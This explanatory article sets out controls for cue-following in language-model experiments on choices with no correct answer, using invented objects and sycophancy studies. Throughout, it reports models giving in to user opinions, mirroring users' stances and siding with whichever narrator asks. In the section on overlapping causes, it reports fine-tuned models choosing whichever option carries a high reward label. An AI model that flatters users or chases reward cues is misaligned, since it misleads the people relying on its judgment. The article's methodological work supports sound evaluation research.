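# Controls for cue-following in language-model experiments that use tasks with no correct answer

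## Why a choice with no correct answer can mislead

Controls for cue-following are comparisons that researchers make to find out why a language model picked one option over another. They matter most in experiments where no option is correct. For example, a researcher might ask a model which of two made-up objects it prefers and treat the choice as a sign of what training has done to the model. That inference fails if something in the prompt steered the model towards the same option, and many parts of a prompt can do this.

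### Fine-tuning, and the appeal of arbitrary choices

A language model acquires its general abilities in pre-training, by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training. The *fine-tuning* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as adapting a pre-trained model to a task or domain by training it further on data from that task. Usually each example pairs a prompt with the response the trainers want, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such responses more likely. The base model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, whatever other training it has already had.

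Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on choices that depend on taste. They generated 500 questions that each offered a safer and a riskier option, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. Those two options are worth the same on average, so a cautious person and a bold one can reasonably choose differently. The researchers trained the models to take the riskier option every time, and flipped all the labels to train the opposite preference.

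That item is a task with no correct answer because no fact ranks its options, so there is no accuracy to score. The category includes invented objects, arbitrary picks (such as a number between 0 and 999) and matters of opinion, but it has no sharp boundary. For example, another of Betley and colleagues' items offers a 90% chance of one car or a 50% chance of five. The second option is worth far more on average, and only a strong dislike of risk would favour the first.

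Tasks with no correct answer appeal to researchers because they seem to rule out the influence of prior knowledge. A model that answers a factual question correctly after fine-tuning may have already known the answer. It cannot have known anything about newly invented objects, so it seems that a consistent choice between them must come from the training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives this as its reason for using nonsensical traits. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, then checked whether the models did the same in ordinary chat. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) applies a related check to syllogisms, which do have correct answers. The pre-trained model scored at chance, which suggests that earlier knowledge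 had not leaked into the test.

The bees are strong evidence because hardly any model would mention them unprompted. A choice between two options is much weaker evidence. The model has to pick one, so it will pick the target half the time even if it has no preference, and any lean in either direction will look systematic. *Story Imprinting* also includes an experiment of this kind, in which the model must choose between a spreadsheet task and a task of comforting someone. The researchers trained separate copies on stories whose helper seemed to like spreadsheets, to dislike them, or to have no attitude, so that the copies' choices could be compared.

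Experiments that use choices with no correct answer need controls because models favor some options even before anyone fine-tunes them. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five released models, with no special training for the task, to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities. Each pair appeared in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the larger number 70 to 79% of the time, depending on the model. They tended to prefer names that start with a vowel, and to reject fictional cities with long names even though there were no facts about those cities to look up.

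A systematic choice need not be a learned behaviour, meaning a tendency produced by the training under study, because the model may already have had that tendency. When Betley and colleagues asked the unmodified GPT-4o to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "balanced" or "cautious" in well over half of cases. These answers are self-descriptions rather than choices, but they suggest an existing tendency towards caution. A researcher who trained GPT-4o to be careful and tested it only afterwards would credit the training with some caution that was there before.

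### What else can move the choice

A cue is anything in the prompt that points to one option without being part of the question, such as a suggested answer, a user's stated opinion, or a label attached to one of the choices. Cue-following means choosing an option because a cue points to it, for whatever reason. When the cue is the user's opinion, cue-following is usually called sycophancy, but that word often implies a wish to please, which the choice alone does not show.

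Whether a cue changes a model's answer depends on how strongly the model already favored that answer and how strongly the cue pushes against it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately by comparing the probability a model gives each option with and without a suggestion placed before the question. Without the suggestion, the model's own answer has a lead over the suggested one, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested option can become the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

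In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from five families, the push from a user's plain "I think the answer is" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. The lead of the model's own answer grew several-fold over the same range, so models changed firmly held answers much less often. These questions came from tests of knowledge and had correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to questions without them. In a choice between two options, if the model's own answer leads by 4 in log-odds, a push of 1 raises the probability of the suggested option from about 2% to about 5%. If the two options start level, the same push raises it from 50% to 73%.

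When a question is about invented objects, no fact supports one option over the others. Models still favor some options, such as vowels, but without a known correct answer, a suggestion can more easily change their choice. Even a very slight suggestion can do this. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that only mentions that a given letter is among the options. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that this letter was the answer.

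Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, reached a similar conclusion by studying uncertainty. They put each question to a model many times (100 times for the open models) and noted whether it always gave the same answer. In a separate run they let the model answer, suggested a different option and counted how often it switched. Averaged over seven models, switching was 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more common on questions where the repeated answers had varied, depending on the dataset. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B on economics, which switched on 7.0% of the questions it had answered consistently and 77.2% of the others. The 77.2% figure needs some caution because the published rates imply that it rests on only about 35 of the 844 questions. For one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the switching rate hardly differed between the two kinds of question on two of the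 four datasets. These questions again had correct answers, and the uncertainty came from not knowing them. A model choosing between imaginary objects is in a different condition because there is no correct answer to know, but this seems unlikely to weaken the effect of a suggestion.

Following a cue can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about either object, and hears another person in the room say the left one is better, would be sensible to choose it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models follow a claim more often when the prompt describes its source as more reliable. But even when following the cue is reasonable, the resulting choice is poor evidence of a preference.

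Position bias, a tendency to choose an option for its place in the list or its label, can occur without any suggestion in the prompt. In Blumer and colleagues' comparisons of baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini split almost evenly on the same names, but GPT-5 Mini chose the first option only 39% of the time when the options were fictional cities. Because the bias varies by model and task, a researcher cannot measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

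A model's choice may come from learned behaviour, cue-following, position bias or a mixture of them, and the answer looks the same in every case. When two of these causes vary together, each is a confound for the other, because either could explain the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known medical example in which a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray, and its answers looked right as long as hospital and disease were correlated.

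The causes can also overlap. Fine-tuning may itself teach a model to follow cues, even though the researcher meant to study a different learned behaviour. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with reward labels beside the options then chose the option with the high label 99 to 100% of the time. They did so even when that label was placed at random, although the questions had correct answers.

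### A worked example

Suppose a team invents two kinds of object, dravits and molpens, and fine-tunes a model to prefer dravits. To test it, they ask the model to choose between a dravit (the target) and a molpen. Suppose also that its probability of choosing the target follows a simple rule:

probability of choosing the target = 0.5 + L + C·c + P·p

The 0.5 is the score an indifferent model would get. L is the model's preference for the target. C is the strength of its cue-following, and c is +1 if the cue names the target, −1 if it names the other option, and 0 if there is no cue. P is the strength of its position bias, and p is +1 if the target comes first in the list and −1 if it comes second.

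Let L = 0.05, C = 0.25 and P = 0.10. This model has a slight preference for dravits, a marked tendency to follow cues, and a moderate tendency to choose the first option. Suppose every prompt in the test opens with the user saying they like dravits and lists the dravit first. Then c and p are both +1 in every prompt, and the model chooses the target with probability 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.90.

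Nine choices in ten look like a strong learned preference. But a model with no preference whatever (L = 0), and the same response to cues and order, would score 0.85 on this test. The preference accounts for 5 of the 40 points above chance. Nor can the team find that out from its own data, because the test only ever reveals the sum of L, C and P. Very different models give the same result:

| Model | L | C | P | Score on the test |
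|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference, follows cues, favours the first option | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Strong preference, ignores cues and order | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| No preference, follows cues strongly, favours the first option | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

More data of the same kind would not help. After 1,000 independent trials, the team could report an accurate 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.88 to 0.92, but the interval would describe the combined effect of everything influencing the choice. Adding fifty more pairs of invented objects would not separate these influences if the user always praises the target and the target always comes first.

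The rule is a simplification because it adds up the influences as separate amounts, when real ones can amplify each other. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four models to settle bets on factual questions between a user and a friend. All four leaned towards whichever answer came last, and they sided with the user more strongly when the user's answer was last. In the rule, C would then depend on p. L also includes any preference for dravits that the base model already had, so even a clean measurement of L shows the effect of fine-tuning only when compared with the same measurement on the base model.

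The example misleads because c and p never change. Four controls address this, and a combination of them can recover the 0.05. A cue-free baseline removes the cue and changes nothing else, which sets c to 0. Reversing or counterbalancing the cue points it at each option equally often across otherwise identical prompts, so a model that only follows cues will switch options with it. A random cue points to an option the experimenter has drawn by chance, so it holds no information about the options. In the openly random version, the experimenter also tells the model this in the prompt. Option permutation changes the order or labels of the options, so that the target is not always in the place the model favours.

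## Cue-free baselines: what the model answers when nothing is suggested

A cue-free baseline shows how often the model chooses an option without the cue. In the dravit example, the team deletes the sentence in which the user says they like dravits but still lists the dravit first. The model then chooses the dravit 65% of the time, compared with 90% when the user praises it, so the cue accounts for 25 percentage points. The baseline is still 15 points above chance, and the team cannot tell how much of that comes from a preference for the dravit and how much from position bias, because the dravit comes first in every prompt.

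### Running the comparison

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a strict version of this control on questions of opinion. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether what the narrator did was wrong or acceptable. The stories come with consensus labels, but the researchers did not treat these as correct answers and measured only changes of verdict. In each test the model sees the story, a verdict it gave earlier, a line from the user (such as an opposing opinion) and a request to answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps every other byte, including the request. The line's effect on a story is the share of runs in which the model changes its verdict when the line is present, minus the share when the line is absent.

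The researchers subtract within each story and then average the differences, so each story is compared with its own baseline. This also avoids comparing averages over different stories, an easy mistake with pooled rates when one condition loses more unusable replies than the other.

Each item needs many runs, because one answer doesn't show how often the model would give it. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers per story before the test began. Even 21 identical answers do not prove that the model always gives that verdict, since a model that gives the other verdict 13% of the time would still produce such a run about once in twenty tries. Reading only the model's most likely answer can also miss this variation. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives in to the user on 20% of draws, its most likely response is still to keep its answer,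 so this method would record a rate of 0%. They drew 20 answers per question instead.

When the user mildly disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control, averaged over all the stories. The increase was 91.7 points on the ten stories where its earlier answers in the repeated runs had been most divided, and 17.5 points on stories where all 21 answers had agreed. The average therefore depends heavily on how many divided items the researcher includes.

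### Why one neutral run is not enough

In many experiments, a model answers each question once without the cue and once with it, and researchers count how often the answer changes. But answers also change between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model chooses between a dravit and a molpen, and picks the dravit with probability q on each run, independently of its other answers. Two cue-free runs disagree if the model picks the dravit and then the molpen, or the reverse. Each order has probability q(1 − q), so the runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q = 0.5 and 32% when q = 0.8. The rate can be higher with more options. A model that is equally likely to pick any of four objects gives a different answer on the second run 75% of the time.

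The problem gets worse if researchers keep only the items where the model initially rejected the target, as they naturally might when looking for switches. Suppose a team is testing the model that chooses dravits 65% of the time without a cue. The team asks about each pair once, keeps the pairs where the model chose the molpen, and asks about those again with the user's praise for dravits added. The model now chooses the dravit in 90% of them. That figure greatly overstates the effect of the praise, because the model would have switched in 65% of these pairs if the team had repeated the neutral prompt. The praise accounts for only the other 25 points.

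The team cannot work out the self-disagreement rate from the overall share of dravits either, so it needs repeated runs on each pair. A model that chooses dravits in half of all pairs may be indifferent about every pair, in which case two runs disagree half the time. It may instead firmly prefer the dravit in half the pairs and the molpen in the rest, in which case two runs never disagree.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured random switching by putting the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of multiple-choice knowledge questions. This changed 1.1 to 4.2% of answers, depending on the model. When they instead added that a Stanford professor favoured a different option, the ten models switched to it on 7.0 to 18.7% of questions. Most of these switches are clearly not random. But another of their cues changed only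 2.2% of a Gemini reasoning model's answers, compared with 1.4% for the neutral phrase, and the margins of error overlap.

These low rates of random switching come from questions with correct answers, most of which the models knew. Chua and Evans also set the models to give their most likely response, which removes most of the randomness. The method applies to invented objects, but the 1 to 4% rate does not, because a model with no preference between two objects, answering at an ordinary level of randomness, could switch half the time.

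The formula 2q(1 − q) assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. This is true when each run starts a new conversation, but not when the model can see its earlier answer, because models tend to repeat their earlier answers. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, models asked to answer again with no pushback changed their verdict far less often than they would have if their answers were independent. A researcher who used the formula there would subtract too much. The right baseline for a two-turn experiment is another two-turn conversation with the same earlier answer but no cue.

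The switch rate also depends on which earlier answer the conversation contains. If the model usually calls an action acceptable but said "wrong" in the run the researcher happened to keep, it may return to its usual verdict when asked again. Huang and Zhang tested this by replaying such unusual answers. When the user disagreed, nine of ten models changed back 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than in the control, and exactly what the user said made little difference. From the switch rate alone, this would look like deference to the user.

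### Correcting for random switching

With three or more options, a researcher can estimate random switching from the cued runs themselves. Suppose there are n options, the model first chose one of them, and the cue points to a different one. If the model now switches, it can go to the cued option or to one of the n − 2 options that are neither its first choice nor the cued one. The cue gives it no reason to choose any of those, so switches to them are a measure of noise. If random switching is equally likely to land on every option, each gets the same share, and the cued option gets one such share as well. Subtracting that share leaves the effect of the cue:

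excess switching = rate of switching to the cued option − (rate of switching to all other uncued options ÷ (n − 2))

For example, suppose the model chooses from four objects, and it switches to the cued object in 30% of runs and to one or the other of the two remaining objects in 20%. Random switching then accounts for 20 ÷ 2 = 10 of the 30 points, leaving an excess of 20 points.

The assumption that noise spreads evenly is often wrong for arbitrary choices. A model that ignores cues might pick the four objects 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the time. Suppose its first answer is the object it picks most often, and the cue names the one it picks second most often. On the next run, it picks the cued object 30% of the time and the other two 20% of the time combined. These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives an excess of 20 points, although the cue had no effect.

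Drawing the cued option at random for each item solves this on average. The cue then names the runner-up no more often than it names either of the unpopular objects, so the expected rates are 16.7% for the cued object and 33.3% for the other two together, and the expected excess is zero. Repeated cue-free runs solve it more directly, because they measure how often the model picks the runner-up without a cue, which here is 30% of the time.

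With two options the formula is undefined, because n − 2 is zero and a random switch has no third option to land on. The researcher instead has to run the model repeatedly without the cue, estimate how often it picks the target, and subtract that rate from the rate with the cue. This takes a fair number of runs. If the true rate is 50%, 20 runs on one pair will usually give an estimate between 30% and 70%. Averaging over 100 pairs, with 20 runs each, gives the overall rate to within about 2 points.

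The two methods can also disagree because a sentence such as "are you sure?" may make the model switch more often to every option, not just the cued one. The formula subtracts this general increase, since it affects the uncued options too, while a comparison with cue-free runs counts it as part of the cue's effect. The formula is therefore better for measuring whether the model follows the cue, and the comparison is better for measuring how much the sentence distorts the choice.

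### What the baseline must hold fixed

A comparison with a baseline is reliable only to the extent that the two prompts match. Gupta and colleagues show how much can go wrong in their audit of SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. SycEval presents a scripted user objection, either after the model has answered or as part of the question, and records whether the model gives in. Its headline result is that objections included in the question cause more sycophancy than later ones. The rates were 61.75% and 56.52% on mathematics questions, but did not differ significantly on medical ones.

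In the weakest form of the late objection, the user says only that they think the model is wrong and asks whether it is sure. In the early objection, the model has not answered yet, so the user names an answer instead. Any difference in results could therefore come from the timing or from the named answer. SycEval has no condition that separates the two, so Gupta and colleagues created one by adding "I think the answer is" and an option to the late objection. They then measured the follow rate, which is how often the model's final answer matched the one the user was pushing.

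The table gives the results in percentage points. The original comparison is the sum of the other two columns. A negative figure for timing means models gave in less when the objection came first.

| Model and format | Original comparison | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of timing, with an answer named in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
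| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.3 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Early objections appear to cause more caving in all five rows of the original comparison. When both prompts name an answer, the result reverses in three of those rows. The other two rows are both from Qwen3-4B, and a full rerun of that model's multiple-choice test gave nearly the same figures.

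SycEval's objections come in four strengths, which allows a further check. The two strongest name an answer whether the objection comes early or late, so if naming is responsible, adding a named answer should matter only at the two weakest. In the free-form test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding one raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest strengths, and by 5.9 and 4.3 points, neither of them significant, at the two strongest. The effect of naming ranges from 14.1 to 49.5 points across the audit, but the top figure comes from one strength of objection on one model.

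The repaired comparison is still imperfect. In the early version of the multiple-choice test, the user asks why a given option is the answer. In the late version, the user states an opinion and adds that the model is wrong. These prompts differ in tone and in how directly they contradict the model, so the reversed results may partly reflect wording as well as timing. The audit also does not show how much of SycEval's published gap comes from naming, because SycEval tested proprietary models and Gupta and colleagues tested small open ones. It does show that the original comparison cannot support a conclusion about timing.

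### Length, format and position of instructions

Deleting a cue makes the prompt shorter, and length alone might affect the answer. A filler prompt tests for this by adding a sentence about as long as the text under study but with no suggestion or instruction. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested whether asking for a concise reply changes how often models give in to a user who argues for a wrong answer. In their filler sentence, the user mentions having looked at the question again that evening.

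Llama-3.1-8B gave in 59.5% of the time with no extra sentence, 70.0% with the filler and 68.2% with the request to be concise. The request seems to raise this rate by almost 9 points when compared with no extra sentence, but has no measurable effect when compared with the filler. The filler made almost no difference to the two Qwen models in the same test, so researchers can't subtract a standard allowance for length. Perhaps the filler is also not completely neutral, since a user who has gone back to a question may seem more sure of the answer.

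The audit's "baseline" condition omits the extra sentence but still contains the user's answer and an argument for it, so it is a baseline for the format instruction and not for the cue. Readers of such experiments need to check what a baseline leaves out, because they can't infer this from the name.

Gupta and colleagues also changed where an instruction appeared. Benchmarks often tell the model to reply with a single letter so that a program can grade the answer. Putting this instruction in the original question instead of the user's objection raised caving by 19.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points on Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The difference between the models is statistically significant (p = 0.0059), but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons in the study. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions.

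A cleaner test used SycEval's free-form questions, where the researchers could move the identical sentence. Moving it into the question reduced caving by 5.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B the change was 0.7 points, and an equivalence test confirmed that any real effect was smaller than 4.5 points. Part of the explanation may be how much the model writes before committing to an answer. In the multiple-choice test, Llama typically replied with a single character when the instruction came with the objection and with 284 characters when it came with the question.

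All of these questions had correct answers. The follow rate does not depend on which answer is right, so a team could run the same audit on invented objects such as dravits and molpens, though the size of the effects may well differ. The team would need to keep the wording and position of the format instruction the same with and without the cue, and check that removing the cue does not also remove the only mention of an option.

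### Is any prompt neutral?

Researchers sometimes call a prompt neutral when it lacks only the feature they are studying. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), for example, compares prompts in which the model plays a casual friend with a "neutral" prompt that drops this role. The neutral prompt still begins with the user's position and asks whether the model agrees, so the cue remains. *SyPS* (2026) measures how the framing of a prompt affects sycophancy, and its neutral prompt asks for one to three sentences and tells the model to state its view clearly. This is a fair baseline only for framings that include the same instructions, because asking for a clear view could itself make a model more willing to disagree.

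Even the grammatical form of a sentence can act as a cue. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared yes/no questions with statements of the same content. The prompts had no clear correct answer and covered hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. The researchers wrote ten versions of each statement, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the claim was in the first or third person, and whether it was affirmative or negative. Two language models then graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

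In UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, questions scored close to zero on the graders' scale, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher, according to the summary. Scores rose further when the user claimed to believe the statement, and again when the user claimed to be convinced of it. First-person claims also scored higher than the same claims about "the user". A researcher who used a plain statement as the baseline for "I am convinced that" would therefore miss much of the effect, because the plain statement already raises the score.

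The question may still not be neutral. The 24 points are a grade for the whole reply, not a rate of choosing one option. Questions would score low on such a scale anyway, because a reply can hardly flatter an opinion that the user has not expressed. A yes/no question also mentions only one side, so Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, and answering "yes" to both or "no" to both reveals a bias towards that word.

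The best baseline therefore depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Yao and colleagues used both the bare question and the question preceded by their sentence that merely mentions an option. Every speaker they tried influenced the answer relative to the bare question, including a stranger who is almost always wrong. Relative to the mention, that stranger had almost no influence on models that had only been pre-trained, but a professor or the user still had some. The bare question is the right baseline for measuring how far a prompt distorts a choice, and the mention is better for testing whether the model gives weight to the speaker.

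Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, built matched pairs on a larger scale. They started from 8,234 multiple-choice items in which a user expresses an opinion before asking a question, and made a twin of each by removing the opinion and as little else as possible. They gave the option agreeing with the user each of the two answer labels equally often. They called the opinion's effect the belief push and measured it much as Yao and colleagues did, by how far the opinion raises the model's log-odds for the agreeing option over the other.

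A model that would have agreed with the user anyway gets a belief push of zero. Simply counting agreement would not separate this case from cue-following, which matters especially on questions of opinion, where a model may give the same answer as the user without the cue. Removing the opinion also shortens the prompt, so some of the push could come from length. A version that replaces the opinion with filler text of the same length would help test this.

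Telling the model to disregard the cue is no substitute for removing it. When Hassani and colleagues instructed their three models to be objective, the belief push went up by 8 to 29%. Adding such an instruction to the baseline alone would also introduce a new difference between the prompts.

They also used the cue-free answers to check their attempts to remove sycophancy by editing the models' internal activity. If an edit changes what the model chooses when no one has expressed an opinion, it has altered the model's ordinary preferences and not just its response to the user's opinion. Similarly, a model that chooses dravits more often after fine-tuning, but only when the user praises them, has become more responsive to praise.

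Cue-free runs are useful even when an experiment already compares two opposite cues. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gave models image questions that had correct answers, together with a hint that either preserved or swapped the roles in the question. Qwen3 scored 4.95 points higher with the role-preserving hint than with the swapped one. Compared with runs without a hint, the role-preserving hint lowered accuracy by 0.72 points and the swapped hint lowered it by 5.66 points. The gap therefore came almost entirely from the harm done by the misleading hint, which comparing the two hints alone could not have shown.

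## Reversing the cue: pointing it at each option in turn

Removing a cue also shortens the prompt and leaves the user without an opinion. Reversing the cue, or counterbalancing it, avoids both changes because the two versions of the prompt contain a sentence of the same kind and length, and only the option it favours differs.

### The arithmetic

To counterbalance the dravit test, the team writes every prompt in two versions, one where the user says they like dravits and one where they say they like molpens. The list order stays the same, and each version starts a new conversation so that the model cannot see its other answer. Every pair of objects has to appear in both versions, because if the user praised dravits in half the pairs and molpens in the other half, any difference between the halves could come from the objects.

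Under the simple additive rule, the cue adds C to the probability of choosing the dravit in one version and subtracts C in the other. With X as the dravit and Y as the molpen, this gives:

cue effect = (rate of choosing X with the cue on X − rate of choosing X with the cue on Y) ÷ 2

preference without the cue = (rate of choosing X with the cue on X + rate of choosing X with the cue on Y) ÷ 2

The example model chooses the dravit 90% of the time when the user praises dravits and 40% when the user praises molpens. The cue effect is therefore 25 percentage points, and the estimated preference is 65%, the same as the cue-free rate. Like the cue-free rate, this estimate is still mixed with position bias.

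### Where the plain mean fails

Suppose another model chooses X 95% of the time with the cue on X and 45% with the cue on Y. The mean of these rates is 70%, but the model chooses X 80% of the time without a cue. The mean is lower than the rate without a cue because a cue can raise a rate of 80% by at most 20 points but can lower it by up to 80.

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of a choice, so a rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. Here, 95% is odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94, and 45% has log-odds of −0.20. The mean of the two log-odds is 1.37, which converts back to a rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.37), or about 80%. Half the difference between them is 1.57, which is the strength of the cue's effect.

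A model that gives the same answer under both cues may be resisting the cue, or its preference may be too strong for this cue to overturn, because the same push changes a firm preference much less than a weak one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these possibilities by measuring a model's view of each moral dilemma with numerical ratings and then fitting a curve to its forced choices. Most of the information about the push comes from dilemmas on which the model is nearly undecided. Models are often nearly undecided between invented objects too, so these choices are good for detecting cue-following but poor for showing that a model is immune to it.

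Log-odds are infinite, however, when the model makes the same choice in every run. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count for each option. After 20 identical answers in 20 runs, this gives log-odds of 3.7, but that figure depends heavily on the correction and the number of runs.

### Why the cue-free baseline is still needed

Averaging log-odds recovers the cue-free rate only if the cue pushes equally hard in both directions. The two cued rates cannot show whether it does. Rates of 95% and 45% are compatible with any of these models:

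| Cue-free rate of choosing X | Push towards X (log-odds) | Push towards Y (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 2.40 |

In the first row, praise for X shifts the model's choices twice as much as praise for Y does, while in the last row praise for Y has about three times the effect of praise for X. Unequal effects like these can easily arise after fine-tuning, for example if training has made the model respond to praise for dravits but not for molpens. Only a run without the cue can distinguish these cases.

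Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, included all three conditions. A language model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided, and talked to each of 13 assistants for five turns. The 38 topics were in Brazilian Portuguese and mostly contested, although six were matters of settled science, such as whether the earth is flat. A model has a stable position if it reaches the same verdict with all three users, and is mirroring the user if its verdict follows the user's side. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user asked for the model's opinion and 79% when the user argued a case without asking. However, the simulated user adapted to each reply, so the opposing conversations differed in their arguments as well as their direction.

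### Taking both sides of a quarrel

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, reversed the user's side in moral conflicts. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was "the asshole". They selected posts where readers had sided with the writer and someone else was clearly at fault, then had GPT-4o retell each story from that person's point of view. This produced 1,591 pairs. Eleven models judged each post once, answering only "NTA" (not the asshole) or "YTA" (you're the asshole). On average, the models answered "NTA" to both narrators in 48% of pairs.

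A model that flips a coin for every post would clear both narrators in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs, and a model with a fixed view of who was at fault would never clear both. The average is well above both baselines, but individual models vary widely. The table gives percentages of pairs, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Cleared both | Blamed both | Sided with original poster | Sided with the other party | No usable verdict |
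|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Always sides with original poster | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 11 models | 48 | 5 | 24 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 1 | 56 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 27 | 41 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 4 | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all cleared both narrators less often than coin flips would have, but for different reasons. GPT-5 usually sided with the original poster, regardless of who told the story. Gemini blamed both narrators more often than it cleared both. Claude failed to give a usable verdict in half the pairs, and it cleared both narrators in 31% of the rest.

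Random answers would clear both narrators as often as they blamed both, so subtracting the pairs in which a model blamed both gives a fairer measure. Half of what remains is the cue effect from the formula above. With unusable pairs excluded, this effect is about 24 points on average, 36 for Llama-3-8B, 11 for GPT-5 and −6 for Gemini. The average effect is therefore larger than coin flips would produce, but the models still may not be siding with the user.

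A model that clears both narrators could just favour the verdict "NTA". The average figures imply that, among usable pairs, the models cleared 79% of the original narrators and 68% of the rewritten ones. If the two verdicts were independent, the models would clear both narrators in 0.79 × 0.68 = 54% of these pairs. They actually did so in 53%, and the same calculation comes within about 3 points of the actual figure for each of the eleven models. A general leniency would therefore explain the headline result as well as loyalty to the user would.

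Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was asking about "someone". If loyalty to the user explained why the models cleared both sides, they should have done so less often here, but the average rose to 54%. This is evidence against loyalty as the main explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the models often still addressed the person in the story as "you", and each story still gave only one side. The results also changed when the researchers used violations of cultural norms and asked for "yes" or "no". DeepSeek-V3 had cleared both narrators in 65% of the Reddit pairs but answered "yes" to both sides in only 11% of the cultural-norm pairs. Gemini's rate rose from 15% to 49%.

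The pairs are not exact reversals either. GPT-4o's retelling can add sympathetic details, and a model might reasonably find each narrator not at fault based on the account it was given. The published rewriting prompt also tells GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole" with a question about whether *the other person* is. If GPT-4o had followed this instruction, answering "NTA" to both posts would be consistent. The rewritten posts printed in the paper ask about the narrator wherever the question is visible, so GPT-4o seems to have ignored the instruction at least some of the time. Anyone reusing the data should check how often it did.

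### A score that needs no answer key

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, designed a measure for questions without ground-truth labels, and it does reverse the user's stance. They choose one answer as the reference, say A, and add a sentence that leans towards it ("I think maybe it's A") or away from it ("I think it's not A"). The score compares how often the model gives the reference answer in each case:

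S = log₁₀[(rate with nudge towards A + τ) ÷ (rate with nudge away from A + τ)]

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the reference answer ten times as often when the user favoured it. A negative score means the model moved against the user. Both example nudges name A, so any effect of merely mentioning an option should largely cancel out, which is an advantage over a pair of cues that name different options.

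The researchers tested six models on 500 items from each of three sources: the same Reddit forum, pairs of machine-written answers to compare, and contentious debate questions. Most scores were positive. On the Reddit posts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it said "YTA" about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero on the debate questions and −0.35 when the user sounded certain.

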